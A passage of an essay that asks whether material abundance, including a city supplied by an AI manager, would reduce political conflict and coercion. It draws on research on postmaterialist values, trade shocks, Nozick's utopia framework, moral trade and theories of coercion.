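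To test this, interviewers asked people which political goals mattered most to them. Those who chose goals such as maintaining order and fighting rising prices counted as materialists. Those who chose goals such as protecting free speech and giving people more say in government counted as postmaterialists. Those who chose some of each counted as mixed. In six Western European countries in 1970, materialists over 65 outnumbered postmaterialists of the same age by more than 12 to one. Among people aged 18 to 25, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

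Inglehart followed each group of birth years until 2006 to see whether the young became materialists as they aged. Inflation pushed every group towards materialism, but the effect faded, and most groups ended slightly more postmaterialist than they began. As the oldest people died, postmaterialists became a larger share of the population. In the early 1970s materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the six countries and by three to one in the United States. By 2006 postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists in Western Europe and outnumbered them by two to one in the United States.

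The shift has not obviously continued. In the 2017 round of the World Values Survey (2024), an international project whose data Inglehart also used, about 26% of the 2,596 American respondents were postmaterialists and 14% were materialists. That ratio is close to the one he reported for 2006, though the comparison is rough because these are raw counts. The ratio also leaves out the 56% who were mixed, so most Americans in the survey had added other concerns to their material ones rather than replaced them.

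In Western Europe, Inglehart had already found that people born after 1965 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the decade before. He blamed rising inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment, because in his theory postmaterialist values depend on feeling secure, and income is only one source of security. A resident of the example city could have 1,000 times her grandmother's income and still feel insecure if she thought the manager might cut her off.

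Newer evidence from poorer countries fits the theory better. *Materialist and Postmaterialist Value Trajectories and Its Determining Factors* (2025), a conference paper on 24 post-communist countries, uses surveys up to 2022. In most of these countries, people born between 1991 and 2000 are more postmaterialist than their elders, especially in the richer countries. But younger generations also tend to be more educated and less religious, so it is hard to know how much of the change is due to growth. The World Values Survey's eighth round, which began in 2024, may show whether the pattern has held through recent inflation.

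Inglehart expected arguments about redistribution and state ownership to give way to arguments about the quality of life, but he did not conclude that politics would become calmer. He pointed out that voting by social class had declined in most advanced countries. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, he said, abortion and same-sex marriage divided voters much more sharply than class did.

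### Values as a luxury good

Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, apply the idea to voting. In their model, a voter judges policies by

U = (1 − w)M + wP,

where M measures how well the policies serve her material interests, P measures how well they match her values, and w is a weight between zero and one that rises with her income.

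Suppose a rich voter prefers Party A's tax plan by 6 points and Party B's social policy by 4. If w is the weight she gives social policy and 1 − w is the weight she gives taxes, she votes for Party A when 6(1 − w) is greater than 4w, or when w is below 0.6. Her poorer neighbour has the opposite preferences by the same margins, so he votes for Party B when w is below 0.6. If both become rich enough for w to rise above 0.6, they switch parties and still vote against each other, even though neither has changed their opinion of either policy.

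Enke and colleagues derive a similar result for a whole electorate. If everyone's income grows by the same factor and the parties keep the same positions, rich moral liberals move towards the Democrats and poor moral conservatives towards the Republicans. The researchers concede that poor moral conservatives in the United States did not share in income growth as the rich did. Changes in what the parties offered may explain part of their shift towards the Republicans. An earlier version of the paper, *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization*, predicts that the parties themselves will move further apart on social issues.

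A survey of 1,198 American voters tested whether social issues matter more to voters as income rises. Each voter gave an opinion on five economic issues, such as taxes and health care, and five social ones, such as abortion and immigration. Each then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much they mattered in choosing a candidate. Going from the lowest income bracket (under $10,000) to the highest (at least $150,000) added 1.1 points to each social issue, a 13% increase from a base of 8.4. This raises the total for all five social issues from 42 points to between 47 and 48.

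That is a small effect for such a large difference in income. In the same data, the most religious respondents gave each social issue about three points more than the least religious, other things being equal. Even if the relationship with income held for a 1,000-fold increase, the average voter's total for social issues would rise only from 45 to about 58 points, leaving about 42 for issues such as taxes and health care.

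There is also little reason to trust the relationship that far. The model depends on absolute income, but in a survey taken at one time, people with more money also rank higher than their neighbours. If their higher rank frees them to vote on principle, making everybody 1,000 times richer would not free more people to do so.

The difference is larger in the voting data. Enke and colleagues used two datasets, one covering American elections from 1988 to 2020, to compare people whose values and economic interests favor different parties. Rich moral liberals were about 35% more likely to vote Democratic than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican. In the version published in 2025, they use this result to caution against the common view that values motivate working-class voters in particular. The evidence is all correlational, so something else associated with income might explain the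 difference.

The main weakness of Inglehart's and Enke's surveys as evidence for the claim about abundance is that they can show what people care about relative to other things, but not whether there is less to fight about overall. The two weights in the model always add up to one, and each respondent's points always add up to 100, so someone who came to care half as much about every issue would give the same answers as before. Inglehart's question has the same limitation because it asks people to choose between goals.

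Disputes about values can also be more heated than the disputes about money they replace. Jung and Clifford examine 21 values in *Varieties of Values* and argue that moral ones are uniquely divisive. If they are right, a country could have fewer disputes than before and still be more bitterly divided.

### What import competition did to American politics

Some disputes over values may have economic causes. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made competing goods lost many jobs. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied how politics changed in those towns.

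Autor and colleagues measured each area's exposure by how fast Chinese imports grew in the industries that employed its people. Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more, which might affect politics in other ways, so they isolated the part of the growth that came from China's increased capacity to export. The table compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

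| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed area |
|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5.2 percentage points |
| Donations from left-leaning donors, 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Donations from moderate donors, 2002–2010 | No clear effect |
| Donations from right-leaning donors, 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress, 2002–2010 | +11.8 percentage points |
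| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–2016 | +13.2 percentage points |

Moderate Democrats lost the most seats. Conservative Republicans gained in counties with a white majority, and liberal Democrats gained elsewhere. Autor and colleagues describe the evidence as strong but not definitive. Some of the estimates, including those for right-leaning donors and conservative Republicans, barely meet the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. The parties in Congress had been moving apart since the late 1970s, so competition from China cannot have started the trend.

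Autor and colleagues offer several explanations for why losing a factory would push people towards the extremes. Areas that lost jobs needed more public money and collected less tax, so different groups may have competed harder for what was left. Hardship may also make people identify more strongly with their own race or nation, and politicians can win votes by encouraging this. The researchers also cite studies finding that French and German regions more exposed to trade with low-wage countries gave more votes to the far right.

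This is more favorable to the claim about abundance than Enke's model is. If insecurity drives part of the conflict over immigration or national identity, removing the insecurity should reduce it. People in the example city don't live on wages, so they can't lose their livelihood that way. But the United States was already one of the richest countries when these towns turned against moderates. Its high national income did not protect people from the effects of their personal losses, just as the widow's wealth did not make up for her lake house.

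One of the two American studies links concern with values to high income, and the other links extreme politics to economic loss. These findings need not conflict, because the studies measure different things. A man who has lost his job may care mainly about finding another and, believing that foreigners compete with him for work, vote for a candidate who promises to keep them out. Making him secure might change his vote on immigration, but security would probably not change his neighbour's view of abortion if she had held it whether or not she had money.

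### Fewer laws about private life

The evidence most favourable to the claim concerns private conduct. In 1981, 44% of people in Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany said homosexuality was never justifiable. By 2006, 21% did, according to Inglehart. In the same countries, the share who agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce fell from 34% in 1990 to 20% in 2006.

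Laws changed in the same direction. England and Wales stopped prosecuting most private sex between adult men in 1967, and Ireland did so in 1993. Irish voters removed the constitutional ban on divorce in 1995. These changes ended real coercion, because the old laws had sent people to prison or kept them from remarrying.

Inglehart's theory explains why growth might have helped. He argues that frightened people seek strong authorities and accept their demands for conformity, while people who feel secure are more tolerant of those who live differently. If so, abundance can weaken the wish to impose a view of the good life, even though scarcity doesn't cause that wish. For example, the Puritans might have been less inclined to suppress dancing if they had grown up feeling safe.

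But wealth is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of tolerance. France dropped its law against sodomy in 1791, when it was poor by modern standards. Singapore kept its law against sex between men until 2022, long after it had become richer than Britain, and some oil-rich states still have such laws.

Rich countries have become more coercive in other ways. The share of Americans behind bars more than quadrupled between the early 1970s and the late 2000s. Many governments required people to wear seat belts, banned smoking in restaurants and prohibited employers from refusing to hire women. Many people with postmaterialist values support the hiring rule, but it is still coercion, however well justified. As countries grew richer, they used less coercion over sex and marriage and more over health and fair treatment, and there is no common unit for adding up these changes.

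### How far the record can be stretched

Output per person in the countries that industrialised first has risen perhaps tenfold since the mid-nineteenth century, which is a little over three doublings. In Western Europe, it roughly doubled during the 36 years that Inglehart studied. A 1,000-fold rise takes ten doublings.

The growth also left most adults dependent on their jobs. No large industrial society has freed its whole population from the fear of losing its income, so someone who believes that plenty ends conflict can fairly say that nobody has tried it yet. But then nothing from the past fifty years, including the decline of class voting and of sodomy laws, can prove or disprove that belief. Anyone who cites the tolerance of rich countries as a success of growth also has to take their prisons into account.

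Judging how coercive a country is by how much its people argue is also a mistake. Two parties can insult each other on television every night without anybody being forced to do anything, and a dictatorship can be very quiet. The mistake is easy to spot because the speaker describes how angry or calm a country is without counting how many people it fines, evicts or imprisons, and for what.

Suppose the example city kept such a count. Before the expansion, it used force or penalties against 30,000 people a year in disputes over taxes, rent and theft, and against 8,000 for breaking rules about how to live. Now the figures are 3,000 and 10,000, and the second includes the 5,000 hunters. Politics has moved almost entirely from income to values, and a resident who followed only the debates might think the city more divided than ever. Yet the number of people coerced has fallen by about two thirds,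 from 38,000 to 13,000, although things got worse for some people, including the hunters.

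## Ways to settle the remaining conflicts without force

The example city still uses force or penalties against 13,000 people a year. The eighth step is to look for alternatives before accepting any of this as unavoidable. Which alternatives could work depends on the conflict. Two people who both want a house on the lake can take turns living in it, but taking turns won't settle a disagreement about whether killing a deer is murder.

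### Four ways to share out the lakeside homes

With 200,000 applicants for 10,000 homes, the manager could auction the homes, give everyone an equal number of points to bid with, hold a lottery, or have the applicants take turns.

| Method | What an applicant can expect | Someone who wants a home far more than most | Someone with little wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | A home if she is among the 10,000 highest bidders | Wins if she can afford to | Usually loses |
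| Equal points | A home if she bids more points than most others | Wins if she gives up other scarce things | Bids on equal terms |
| Lottery | A 5% chance | Has the same chance as anyone | Has the same chance as anyone |
| Rotation | About 18 days a year | Gets the same 18 days | Gets the same 18 days |

An auction is a good way to find out who wants a home most only if the bidders are about equally rich. Suppose one resident has $1 million and would give up 30% of it to live on the lake, while another has $100 million and would give up 1%. The second wins by bidding $1 million against $300,000, although her sacrifice would be much smaller. If the city owned the homes, it could rent them to the highest bidders and share the proceeds among all residents, which would be a small compensation for those who lost. Renting 10,000 homes at $100,000 a year each would bring in $1 billion, or $1,000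 for each of one million residents.

Points that nobody can sell or inherit remove the advantage of wealth. Song compares them with a market for a fixed stock that people can divide, such as time on a small beach. If everyone has equal points and nothing else to spend them on, everyone gets an equal share, however much or little they care about the beach. With logarithmic preferences, the total satisfaction lost by dividing the stock this way is

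loss = B × Σ θᵢ ln(Nθᵢ),

where N is the number of people, B is the sum of the weights they put on the good, and θᵢ is each person's share of that sum. Suppose Ada's weight is 3 and Ben's is 1. The best division gives Ada 75% of the time, and the loss from splitting it equally is 4 × (0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5), or about 0.52. They would lose the same amount if the manager divided the time ideally but closed the beach for 12% of it.

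Points work better when people can spend them on several scarce things. If the same points can also go toward an evening with a popular singer, Ada can show how much the beach matters to her by giving up the singer and putting all her points on the beach. But the ban on selling points also prevents trades that both sides want, and somebody has to enforce it. In Song's simulations, markets do better when land and other wealth belong to different people, and equal points do better when the same people have both.

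A lottery allocates homes without regard to wealth or anything else, including how much each applicant wants one. If 20,000 of the applicants want a lakeside home intensely, about 1,000 of them will get one, and the other 9,000 homes will go to people who might have been nearly as happy elsewhere. Letting winners sell would move some homes to people who want them more, but it would favour the rich again.

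Rotation gives everyone 18 days a year by the lake, which is enough for a holiday but not for bringing up children there. Those days add up to three years over 60 years of adult life, and a household could take them all in one turn. If people had 500 years of adult life, the turn would last 25 years, long enough to raise a family, but the last household in the queue would wait 475 years for it.

The city can use different methods for different applicants. Suppose 24,000 of the 40,000 applicants who turned down every substitute would be content with a month a year. The manager can serve them with 2,000 homes, each shared by 12 households, and the other 16,000 applicants can draw lots for the remaining 8,000 homes. For those in the lottery, the chance of a permanent home rises from one in four to one in two, and 8,000 applicants go without instead of 30,000.

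Those 8,000 must still stay out of the houses they didn't get. People who call a lottery or an auction peaceful often don't say what happens to someone who ignores the result. Rotation may need the most enforcement, even though it seems the gentlest method. If each of 10,000 homes changed occupants 20 times a year, there would be 200,000 departures a year. If one household in 1,000 refused to leave, the manager would have to remove 200 a year.

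An applicant who agreed to the draw has little reason to complain if she loses, but the current occupants never agreed to give up their homes. The city could avoid evicting them by allocating homes only as they become vacant. If people stay for 50 years on average, then each year 200 homes become available and each of the original 200,000 applicants has a one in 1,000 chance of getting one.

### Living apart

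The widow's son would object to a lottery for hunting permits as much as to unlimited hunting. One way to settle disputes like this is to let people live in separate communities. In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick lists a few dozen people, including Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and argues that no single kind of life would be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people can found communities, join any that will admit them, and leave when they like, but may not impose their idea of the good life on anyone else.

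A community inside the framework can be as strict as its members want. It may restrict which books circulate or require everyone to share equally, without exception. Nozick allows this because people may agree to restrictions that a government has no right to impose. He also expects communities to improve as people abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones. He doubts that anyone could design the best society in advance, and he thinks people must try ideas in practice rather than only simulate them on a computer. A very capable AI manager might simulate societies much better than he imagined, but residents would still have to want to live in the one it designed.

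In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a related arrangement, a society of many associations that tolerate one another, including some that care little for individual freedom. He argues that the wider society should not try to reform these associations, but that their members must be free to leave. He thinks people can be free to leave even when leaving is hard.

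Scott Alexander's version, in the Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), does make leaving cheap. A wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A united government keeps the colonies from invading or polluting one another, and from broadcasting media into colonies that don't want it. Anyone who wants to leave a colony can get a free ticket out at the government's local embassy.

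Alexander admits that people seldom use the exit rights they already have. Americans can move to another state by getting in a car, yet few do for political reasons. He says property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are.

Abundance would deal with the property and job obstacles to exit, which here means that people can leave a community or its rules for another without losing more than they can bear. A resident whose food, housing and medicine follow her anywhere can move much more easily than one who would arrive with nothing. In *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff objects that for people who are old, sick or poor, Nozick's minimal state is closer to a nightmare than a dream. Unconditional supplies would weaken that objection considerably, but communities could still refuse to admit newcomers, so Alexander's archipelago has a capital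 that accepts anyone.

Abundance could also make small communities practical. A village of 300 can't support a hospital today, but it might if robots did the surgery. Cheap, remote land is more useful to a group than to an individual. Someone who turns down a house in Montana because it is far from her friends might accept it if they came too.

Yet abundance can weaken a protection that exit is supposed to give. Alexander expects people who mistreat others to relent when their workers start leaving, because they need somebody to run the factories. If robots run the factories, a community can lose half its members and be no poorer. The people who leave are better off, but those who stay can no longer win better treatment by threatening to leave too.

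### Who can leave

Children born into a community did not choose it. Nozick says they must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he recognises that a strict community may not want its children to know that a sexually free one exists a hundred miles away. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that children in an isolated community may grow up unable to function anywhere else, so permission to leave would be of little use to them.

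Alexander's government sets rules for raising children and requires every child to take a class about the other communities. This would help, but it overrules parents on a matter they may care about more than any other. The parents who refuse AI tutors for their children are unlikely to welcome weekly visits from a government one. The city would also have to decide how old children must be before it honors their requests to leave, since a seven-year-old may ask to leave just after losing an argument.

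Adults can also have trouble leaving a community. Nozick mentions communities that try to stop members from leaving, and members who owe something to the people they want to leave. A community may have paid for a man's education in return for his promise to work there, or he may have children to support or a crime to answer for. If teaching costs almost nothing, abundance removes the debt for his education but not his duties to his children. A man who has beaten his neighbour should also not escape punishment by moving to another community.

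Communities also change after people have joined. Nozick concedes that telling someone to leave a place where she has spent her life is less reasonable than telling her not to join it. He suggests that before joining, she could insist on a contract that requires the community to compensate her if its rules change. In a rich society this may be poor protection, since money couldn't replace her friends and familiar streets, just as it couldn't replace the widow's lake house.

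### Neighbours, and people who object from afar

Separation works badly when people have to share their surroundings. One community's smoke drifts into another, and people with different views of decency use the same street. Nozick asks whether a village majority may ban public nudity and, if so, whether it may also ban people from appearing in public without a badge showing that they have given to the needy. He says he can't see how to resolve these issues and leaves them open. Technology might settle some of them. For instance, glasses could make naked passers-by look clothed to anyone who would rather not see them naked. The glasses could also hide the statue of the general, but that would satisfy the woman who objects to it no better than a second square would.

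Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) argues that a real version of Nozick's framework would need easier exit and entry and more places to go. Even then, communities would affect one another and need some way to settle their disputes.

Other people object to a practice wherever it happens. Nozick distinguishes communities where people meet face to face from whole nations, where nobody has to look at those who live differently. He says that in a nation, knowing that nonconformists exist may make someone miserable, but it doesn't harm him or violate his rights. This is a good answer to Prude, who objects to what Lewd reads, but not to the widow's son, because deer still die if the hunters move to another valley. Nozick himself remarks that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America made Czarist Russia's practices legitimate.

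Finally, someone has to enforce the right to leave a community. Nozick assigns this to a central authority, which would also stop communities from invading one another and judge their disputes, but he says he has nothing special to add about how to control it. Alexander's united government has an army and would destroy a city that kept its dissidents in. A world of separate communities may need far fewer coercive rules than a single society, but the body that enforces them must be stronger than any community. In the example city, that body would presumably be the manager, and people could not escape it by moving if it supplied every community.

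### Trading across moral differences

When people can't ignore what others do, they may still be able to bargain over it through moral trade, an exchange that people make for the sake of what they think is right. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about preventing litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved.

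Two groups gain most from trading when they value different things. Suppose a group of monks and a group of conservationists each own half of a shore and half of a distant forest. The monks care only about praying by the water, and the conservationists care only about the forest. If the monks trade their half of the forest for the other half of the shore, each group gets all of what it wants instead of half. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the same kind of trade on a larger scale, in which people with ordinary moral views keep the Milky Way and people who want to create as much well-being as possible take the other galaxies.

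The groups may also differ in how soon they want something or in how much risk they will take. They may be able to use the same resources for both aims at once. For example, if one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both happy and wise.

People who almost agree can be harder to reconcile than people with unrelated goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both care about worship but serve different gods. Each has more to gain by trading with an environmentalist than with the other, since no act of worship serves both gods. Trade also does little for groups that each want as much as possible of one very specific thing, such as temples. Abundance may make such groups more common, or at least more important. Once people have all the food and housing they want, they spend additional wealth on whatever they can't get enough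 of, which may be a cause or shrines to themselves.

Bargains over moral aims have an advantage in a rich city because moral concessions don't lose their value when goods become cheap. The hunters may be as hard to buy off with money as Brennan and Freiman's woodworker, but their opponents could instead offer, for example, to drop a campaign to forbid fishing. The widow's son might still refuse to bargain, or he might decide to compromise on his principle because a bargain would save most of the deer and refusing would save none.

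Trade also requires each side to control something the other wants. If the majority can ban what it dislikes, it has no reason to offer the hunters anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse list such bans and the concentration of power among the things that could block moral trade.

### How threats destroy the gains

Now suppose a man who has no interest in hunting announces that he will shoot 100 deer unless the son and his friends give him their turns on the lake. If they give in, they lose their turns and gain nothing they didn't have before he made the threat. If they refuse, he may kill the deer to show he meant it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar case to explain why threats differ from trade. Whether the victim gives in or refuses, he is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without the person making the threat.

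The more someone cares about others, the easier he is to threaten in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the right moral views may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried a threat out. If people did carry threats out, a small share of resources might be enough to destroy most of the gains from trade, because some bad things take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. Abundance adds to the danger, because in a city where robots can breed and house animals for almost nothing, the man could threaten to make a million of them suffer instead of shooting 100.

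AI could help with trade by arranging contracts that nobody can break. This would have solved the trust problem between Prude and Lewd, though not the intrusion into their private lives. But an unbreakable promise is just as useful to the man threatening the deer, because his victims will know that he isn't bluffing.

One way to distinguish an offer from a threat is to ask what the person would do if nobody else cared. If a city pays hunters to stop, a man who has hunted every autumn since he was a boy is selling something when he accepts, but a man who buys a rifle after hearing about the payments is closer to an extortionist. Telling them apart takes judgement, and stopping the second man may take force. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether people with different values could agree on a stable legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

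### Paying together for shared moral aims

Some moral aims fail even though nobody opposes them, because everyone leaves them to somebody else. Suppose the million residents of the example city would all like to restore a distant coral reef that none of them will ever visit. Each resident values a dollar spent on the reef a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on herself, so acting alone, she spends nothing on it. But if everyone gives a dollar, she loses one dollar and the reef receives a million, which is worth as much to her as $1,000 of her own.

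Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the same numbers in a stranger case, where a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values a little. It calls such widely valued things moral public goods, a term from Paul Christiano, and credits the economist Milton Friedman with first identifying the problem. Friedman wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but unwilling to give as much without that assurance.

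The possible gain is much larger than in a swap between two groups. If the monks and the conservationists start with equal shares and always want more of what they value, a swap can at most double what each gets. The gain from the reef grows with the number of people who contribute.

But each resident does best if everyone else pays and she doesn't. If she keeps her dollar, the reef gets one dollar less, which matters to her only as much as losing a tenth of a cent. Social pressure can make people contribute in a village, but Forethought doubts that it works well in groups larger than a few thousand. Its researchers initially hoped that advanced AI would let people solve the problem with voluntary contracts, but found this surprisingly hard. A resident might even alter her own mind so that she no longer valued the reef, and then honestly decline to pay.

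The refund with a bonus that Brennan and Freiman describe helps only up to a point. If the project goes ahead only when all 1,000 members of a group sign, nobody can leave the signing to others. But even if each member has a 99.9% chance of signing, the chance that they all do is only 37%. A lower target makes success more likely, but it also lets people hope that others will reach it without them.

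Historically, taxation has been the method that works for very large numbers of people, but it brings back coercion. A tax to restore the reef may impose no loss on a resident who wants it restored and who voted for the tax because it binds everyone, but taxing her neighbour, who cares nothing for coral, is a coercive trade-off. Taxing only people who say they value the reef would spare him, but it would give those who do value it a reason to lie.

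Abundance alone may not make people generous enough to do without the tax. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. If people give a fixed share of their income to good causes regardless of the results, pooling their money won't increase that share. Pooled money can also pay for bad aims as easily as good ones. Forethought gives the example of a group that agrees to punish wrongdoers excessively.

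### An order for trying them

It makes sense to begin with the methods that take least from anyone, and to decide in advance what would count as failure.

1. Offer substitutes for the scarce thing, then let people share it by turns. This has failed for anyone who says that a part of the thing is no use to her.
2. For what remains, have the applicants choose between points, a lottery and an auction before anyone knows who will win. An auction has failed if nearly all the winners are rich, and a lottery has failed if many of the winners hardly use what they won.
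3. If the dispute is about how to live, let people live apart. This has failed if the people whom a community's rules hurt are children, or if many members complain and nobody manages to leave. It also fails if the objection is to something that happens to a third party.
4. Look for a trade. It has failed if people begin doing something in order to be paid to stop.
5. If most people want the same result, ask them to pay for it together. Voluntary payment has failed if they go on saying that they want it and the pledges fall short.

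The third and fourth methods apply to the 5,000 people who keep hunting after the city bans it. Suppose 2,000 of them stop when their opponents agree to leave fishing alone. Another 2,500 move to a valley whose residents allow hunting, and 500 stay and keep hunting. The manager now has to restrain 500 people instead of 5,000. The widow's son will say that the 2,500 have only moved the killing somewhere else. If most of the city's residents agree with him, they have to either tolerate what they consider murder or send the drones into the valley.

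## Dependence on whoever controls the supply

The manager could stop the 500 residents who keep hunting by withholding the food, power and medicine it supplies until they put away their rifles. This would be quieter than sending drones to scare off the deer. The ninth step is to ask what a resident would lose by refusing to do what the manager wants.

People who describe a rich future usually say how much everyone would receive, but not who could stop the supply or for what reasons. This omission is a mistake because "Nobody will go without" may be true only of people who stay on good terms with the supplier.

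### What refusal would leave

Suppose a resident receives an allowance of 100 a year from the manager and 20 from her own assets. Her neighbour receives an allowance of 50 and 70 from assets. As long as both do what the manager asks, they have the same income of 120 a year.

| | Income if she complies | Income if she refuses | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 120 | 20 | 83% |
| Neighbour | 120 | 70 | 42% |

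If a decent life requires 30, the resident would have less than that if she refused, while her neighbour could refuse and still have more than twice that amount.

Abundance can protect the resident without giving her any more assets. If prices fall until the 20 she has without the allowance buys a very good life, with a comfortable house and excellent doctors, losing the allowance no longer threatens anything she needs. This is a strong argument that plenty reduces coercion, because the threat weakens even if the manager keeps full control of the allowance.

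How far it weakens depends on how soon she has enough. With the logarithmic utility that Drexler assumes, a fall in income from 120 to 20 lowers her utility by ln 6, or about 1.79, and so does a fall from 120,000 to 20,000. If she already has everything she wants at 20, the fall doesn't lower her utility at all. Most people are presumably somewhere in between. They would stop fearing hunger long before they stopped minding the loss of five sixths of their income, so abundance would weaken the gravest threats first.

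Her own income also protects her only if someone will sell to her. If the manager runs every shop, clinic and power line, it can refuse to sell to her as well as stop her allowance, so the neighbour with 70 is no safer than the resident with 20.

### Threats and offers

Some conditions are harmless, such as when the manager offers a larger studio to anyone who will teach a painting class. But a demand for silence in return for medicine has the same form, since in both cases the resident gets something if she complies and goes without it if she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a cure.

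In an influential 1969 essay, Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, which is what would happen to the person in the normal course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than this baseline, and an offer if it would not. A salesman who tries to sell a customer a holiday is making an offer, because she is no worse off if she declines.

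But "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, which Kiener's *Coercion* calls the statistical and moral baselines. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does what he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave plainly prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

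An AI manager partly controls what usually happens, and so partly controls the statistical baseline. If it has paid everyone an unconditional allowance for 20 years and now demands silence in return, it is making a threat on either baseline. If it had demanded silence from the first payment, the same demand would count as an offer on the statistical baseline, but it would still be a threat to a resident who is entitled to the allowance. So the city should decide what people are entitled to before the manager's usual practice becomes the standard.

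Nozick's critics disagree about how much the recipient's preferences should count. Michael Gorr would let them decide every case. But most customers would prefer free electricity, so his view seems to imply that a company coerces people when it threatens to cut them off for not paying. Alan Wertheimer relies on rights instead. He holds that a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave her worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. A manager's wrongful threat to stop the resident's allowance would meet both conditions if she couldn't live decently on 20. If she could live very well on 20, the threat would still wrong her, but she could reasonably refuse.

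Views like Wertheimer's, which count only wrongful threats as coercive, have trouble with justified coercion. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot. The threat looks coercive even though the officer is right to make it. On such views, a manager that enforced just laws would never coerce anybody, however many people it locked up, so a promise to end coercion would be easy to make but would mean very little.

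Whether an offer is coercive may depend on more than what people are entitled to. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. The job improves her situation, but he thinks the offer is coercive because the employer is keeping her from something better. A manager that banned private farms and then offered food in return for obedience would be doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in preventing people from building boats rather than in offering the job.

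Joan McGregor goes further, arguing that it doesn't matter how the weaker party became dependent. In her view, the stronger party coerces the weaker one if the weaker one has nobody else to turn to and the stronger one takes advantage of its power to decide whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm. By this test, a manager that became the only supplier just by outperforming its competitors could coerce residents even if they had no right to its goods. The definition of coercion used here gives the same result when people need the goods.

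No applicant is entitled to a lakeside home, but everyone may be entitled to a fair draw. If the manager leaves its critics out of the lottery, it takes away their equal chance. A condition can also be objectionable because it has nothing to do with the benefit. It is reasonable to require lakeside households to keep the lake clean, but not to vote a certain way. Some conditions may be paternalistic, such as requiring daily exercise in return for an allowance, but residents who can't do without the benefit are under the same pressure whatever the manager's motive.

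Residents who have seen a critic lose her allowance may keep quiet without the manager saying anything. Nozick's account may not count this as coercion, because it requires someone to communicate a threat. Scott Anderson's account focuses on the coercer's power to enforce decisions, so it can treat a standing threat as coercive even when nobody can say which acts it prevented. The city's count of people it fines or evicts would not include residents who keep quiet in this way.

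### Cheques and shares

In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas says the politics of a universal basic income worry him. Most people can now earn income from their labour. If their labour no longer earns anything and they live on a cheque, it matters a great deal who is in power. He calls this arrangement "really dangerous". A negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, has the same weakness because a later government can cancel it.

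Imas thinks "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of productive assets, avoids some of this danger because people would own the source of their income. Choosing the assets is difficult. Patel asks what would happen if people held shares in Anthropic but an unknown robotics company ended up with the profits. An index fund, which holds shares in many companies, would reduce that risk, but it could miss private companies.

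Trammell is less worried about this. He says that, excluding tiny companies, private firms make up well under 20% of the total value of American companies, and he expects the leading AI laboratories to sell shares to the public before long. Imas adds that if freely available models stay only months behind the best ones, all kinds of companies will be able to use them, and a broad stock index will capture the gains. Trammell also suggests that a government could raise a broad tax and buy shares for everybody, instead of seizing the stock of one company that happens to be famous. The government would still need coercion to collect that tax.

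Ownership also takes time to build. Suppose the manager paid half of the resident's allowance in shares that yield 5% a year, and she reinvested everything the new shares earned. After just over 14 years they would yield 50 a year, and she would be in her neighbour's position. Until then she would have 70 a year to spend instead of 120. She might prefer to sell the shares as they arrived, which would leave her as dependent on the manager as before.

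### When the supplier doesn't need the residents

Governments have reasons to treat people well besides kindness. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries also compete, and those that educate their citizens and leave them free to invent have tended to grow stronger.

Some writers on AI fear that machines able to do all of this work would remove these reasons, even if everyone had a generous income. If the residents of the example city went on strike, the power stations would keep running. The residents' good treatment would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, or on institutions that could constrain those in control. People should therefore secure those institutions while others still need their labour.

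The argument may overstate how much depends on work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among people who do work, and human officials and police carry out election results. Voting gives people less power if the machines that run the city take orders from someone who can ignore the result.

### The evidence from oil-rich states

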